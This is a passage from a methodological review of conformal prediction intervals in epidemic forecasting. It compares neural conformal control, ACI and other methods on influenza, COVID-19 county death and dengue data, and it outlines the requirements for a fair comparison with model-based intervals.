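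| Method | Influenza, 1 week | Influenza, 4 weeks | COVID-19, 1 week | COVID-19, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural conformal control | 10.4; 0.134 | 10.5; 0.150 | 5.5; 0.113 | 9.7; 0.213 |
| Conformal with decaying weights | 10.6; 0.113 | 14.5; 0.180 | 7.2; 0.114 | 11.7; 0.217 |
| ACI | 10.9; 0.116 | 13.8; 0.186 | 7.6; 0.118 | 11.3; 0.221 |
| Conformal forecasting RNNs | 12.5; 0.115 | 16.0; 0.182 | 8.0; 0.117 | 13.0; 0.217 |
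| Conformal PID without scorecaster | 17.1; 0.120 | 16.1; 0.195 | 11.4; 0.281 | 10.3; 1.98 |

Neural conformal control had the smallest coverage gap in every column, but its advantage in WIS was less consistent. For influenza, its WIS was 17% lower than the next best method's at four weeks ahead, but at one week ahead it was the worst of the five methods, 19% above the best. The paper nevertheless describes the method as ahead on influenza in general. For COVID-19, its WIS was within 2% of the much simpler decaying-weights method's at all four horizons.

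Even the best influenza intervals missed their target coverage by about 10 percentage points on average. The calibration score does not show the direction of the error, so the intervals may have been too narrow, too wide, or a mix of the two across levels.

Conformal PID control did poorly here, partly because its intervals crossed and sorting them worsened their coverage. Its WIS for COVID-19 four weeks ahead was about nine times that of the other methods. This is compatible with the results for California, New York and Texas, because Li and Rodríguez left out the scorecaster and used a different model's point forecasts.

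The training objective also involves a trade-off between coverage and overall forecast quality, as measured by WIS. When Li and Rodríguez removed the terms that reward correct average coverage and narrow intervals, the one-week-ahead coverage gap rose from 10.4 to 15.4 points for influenza and from 5.5 to 8.8 points for COVID-19. But WIS improved by about 5% for both diseases.

The base forecaster mattered much more than the conformal method. For COVID-19 one week ahead, the method with decaying weights had a WIS of 0.160 with Theta (a simple statistical forecaster), 0.114 with the neural network in the table and 0.051 with Informer (a larger neural network), a threefold difference. With any one of these forecasters, the conformal methods other than PID control differed by at most 13%.

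Neural conformal control may be most useful when the data record is short. In one test, Li and Rodríguez trained it on the ten weeks before the 2021–22 COVID-19 season and followed it for 28 weeks. Its average coverage gap soon fell below 10 points, while the gaps of the other methods were still large in week 10. It could use errors from other regions, whereas the other methods had to wait for errors from the region being forecast. The result comes from a single season, and the method needs careful tuning. Li and Rodríguez ran 100 rounds of automated tuning on each data set and found that the tuning improved performance significantly.

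Adding other data, such as web searches for symptoms, reduced the COVID-19 coverage gap from 5.5 to 5.0 points. For influenza, it raised the average gap from 10.4 to 14.3 points, and the gap varied widely between training runs, although the WIS improved.

### County deaths in spring 2020

Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020), in *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*, built intervals from only five past errors. They forecast cumulative deaths in US counties up to 14 days ahead. For a past forecast f and outcome y, the error is

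$$\Delta=\left|\frac{y}{f}-1\right|$$

with f replaced by 1 if it is smaller. The interval extends either side of the new forecast by the largest of the last five daily errors, expressed as a share of the forecast. Its lower end cannot fall below the last reported total, since cumulative deaths should not decrease.

If the five past errors and the next one are exchangeable and no two are equal, the interval misses only when the next error is the largest of the six, so its coverage is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, or 83.3%.

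Altieri and colleagues used only the five most recent errors because older ones came from a different stage of the outbreak and were less likely to be exchangeable with the next error.

Observed coverage was higher than 83%:

| Counties and period in 2020 | Mean coverage, 7 days ahead | Mean coverage, 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All counties, 11 April to 10 May | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| All counties, 11 May to 20 June | 96.2% | 97.0% |
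| Counties with at least 10 deaths, 11 April to 20 June | 87.9% | 87.9% |

The figures for all counties are easy to achieve because more than 70% of counties had two deaths or fewer by 1 May. If a county has no deaths and the model predicts none, the interval runs from zero to zero and covers the outcome every day until the first death. The third row is more informative because it includes about 700 counties and counts only the days after each one reached ten deaths.

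In those counties, coverage was still about 5 percentage points above 5/6. Forecast errors fell over time, which probably explains part of the excess. The earliest 14-day forecasts were far too low, and those errors widened the intervals for later dates, when the forecasts had improved. In three of the hardest-hit counties, Kings, Queens and the Bronx in New York City, the 14-day intervals covered 99% of outcomes. The seven-day intervals there covered 92%, 80% and 90%, respectively.

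The intervals are also wider than they first appear, because their width is measured against cumulative deaths, most of which are already known when the forecaster issues the interval. In counties with at least ten deaths, the typical width was 47% of the cumulative total seven days ahead and 103% two weeks ahead. Suppose a county has reported 100 deaths, the forecast for next week is a total of 110, and the largest recent error is 20%. The interval runs from 100 to 132 cumulative deaths, or 0 to 32 new deaths around a forecast of 10.

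Altieri and colleagues checked exchangeability by ranking each error together with the five before it. If the errors are exchangeable, each has an average rank of 3.5, and the averages were close to this in most of the counties they examined. They point out that an average near 3.5 doesn't prove exchangeability. If errors rose steadily half of the time and fell steadily the other half, the newest error would have rank 6 half of the time and rank 1 the other half. Its average rank would still be 3.5, but the interval would miss half of the outcomes.

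The evaluation used a single version of the data, downloaded on 21 June 2020, not the counts available on each forecast date. That version still had some reporting problems. On 14 April, New York added 3,778 deaths that it had previously listed as probable. The model extrapolated this jump, so its forecasts for late April were much too high. Counties with poor coverage had usually had a jump in recorded deaths, possibly because of backlogs or recording errors.

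The researchers tuned their method before 10 May, so the second period is a better test than the first. They later made two changes to the underlying forecasts, so the second period was not entirely new data. They designed the intervals in response to the poor coverage of IHME's early model-based forecasts, but judged a direct comparison with other groups' models too difficult, partly because those groups forecast for states or countries and over longer horizons.

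### Dengue with short records

Two studies from 2026 use conformal intervals for forecasts of dengue, a disease for which many surveillance systems have only a few years of data. Both studies mainly test new base forecasters.

*TREA-Net* (Shukla, Panja and colleagues, 2026) takes forecasts from TiRex, a neural network pretrained on many kinds of time series, and corrects them with the output of a compartmental model that includes temperature and rainfall. It learns the correction from long dengue records in Colombia and Nicaragua, and only two numbers need fitting in a new country. The paper treats the first 104 weeks of data from Mexico and Malaysia as the available history and tests eight-week-ahead forecasts on the remaining 104 weeks in Mexico and 166 in Malaysia.

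They built 90% intervals with EnbPI, which sets their width from a moving window of recent errors. With the correction, the eight-week-ahead intervals in Mexico were 29.6% narrower than for TiRex alone, and Shukla and colleagues report no loss of coverage. The average error of the point forecasts fell by less, from 60.1 to 51.2 cases, or 15%. The width of a 90% interval depends on the largest errors, which the correction may have reduced more than the average error. In Malaysia, the point forecasts improved by only 4%, so Mexico is the more favourable case.

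In *Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting*, Goswami, Paul and colleagues (2026) put split conformal intervals around forecasts from three echo state networks on nine dengue data sets. These networks fix their internal connections at random values and train only the final layer, which makes them practical for short records. A version with a long-memory component, called fESN, often gave a good balance between coverage and width.

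Both results support using the better base forecaster, but they don't show that EnbPI or split conformal prediction is better than a model-based interval around the same forecasts.

Dengue data also make calibration harder. Goswami and colleagues found that the correlation between weekly counts in Colombia from 2005 to 2016 faded very slowly as the weeks grew further apart. If forecast errors show some of the same correlation, two years of errors may reflect only one or two outbreaks. Late reporting adds to the problem because, in real time, EnbPI would often calculate its newest errors from incomplete counts.

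### Comparisons with model-based intervals

The influenza tests compare conformal methods only with other conformal methods, and the main COVID-19 test compares a conformal method with an ensemble of many kinds of model. None of these three tests includes a negative binomial or Bayesian posterior predictive interval built around the same point forecasts, so they cannot show how much a forecaster gains by basing the interval's width on ranked errors instead of a probability model. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues' test on UK districts cannot show this either, because its comparator was a network that predicted quantiles directly.

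Studies of recalibration come closer to a direct comparison. Recalibrating the COFFEE model, the FluSight Network models and the German nowcasts improved most of the original forecasts. But a modeller can also use past errors to correct the model itself, for example by re-estimating the size parameter of a negative binomial distribution. Comparing conformal intervals with the model's original intervals does not show whether the conformal step would work better than this correction.

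### What a fair comparison requires

Both methods should start from the same point forecasts, because the threefold difference between base forecasters in Li and Rodríguez's tests would hide almost any difference between ways of setting the interval width. The model-based forecaster should also be allowed to estimate the scatter from the same past errors that the conformal forecaster ranks.

If the model is right, the expected differences between conformal and model-based intervals are small. Suppose log errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and 200 past errors are available. Estimating the standard deviation gives the interval's width with a standard error of about 5% at every level. Using the ranks of the past errors gives a standard error of about 6% for a 90% interval and 8% for a 98% interval. To match the parametric precision, the rank method would need about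 1.6 times as many errors at the 90% level and 2.5 times as many at the 98% level. If the errors are not normal, the parametric width is biased, and more data will not correct it. A comparison therefore needs the outer intervals as well as the central ones.

Each forecast should use only the data available on its date. This applies to the base forecaster's inputs, the past errors used for calibration and any settings researchers tune. Researchers should fix those settings before the test seasons begin. The final evaluation can use revised counts, provided that neither method used them in advance.

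The test should cover several seasons, including some that differ in timing and severity. Susmann and colleagues' evaluation is the longest of these tests, at six influenza seasons, but it uses only one national series. The county-death evaluation covers more than 3,000 counties but only ten weeks of one pandemic. Adding places increases the number of forecasts much more than the number of separate waves.

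Researchers should report coverage separately for growth, peak, decline and quiet periods. They should assign these phases using, as far as possible, only information available when the forecast was issued, and they must use the same labels for both methods.

The main score should be the WIS, calculated from the quantiles a user would receive, after any sorting, and reported with coverage and width. An interval stretched by one constant factor, estimated from past errors, would be a useful third method to compare. If a more complicated conformal method does not score better than this constant stretch, the timing of its adjustments adds little.

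Using the same forecasts for both methods also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two methods issue 200 intervals each, and one covers 90% of outcomes and the other 85%. If the test sets were separate, the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 percentage points. If both methods are tested on the same 200 outcomes, and 15 are covered only by the first method and five only by the second, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. These figures assume that misses are independent. If misses come in runs that triple the variance, this second standard error rises to 3.8 points, and a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance.
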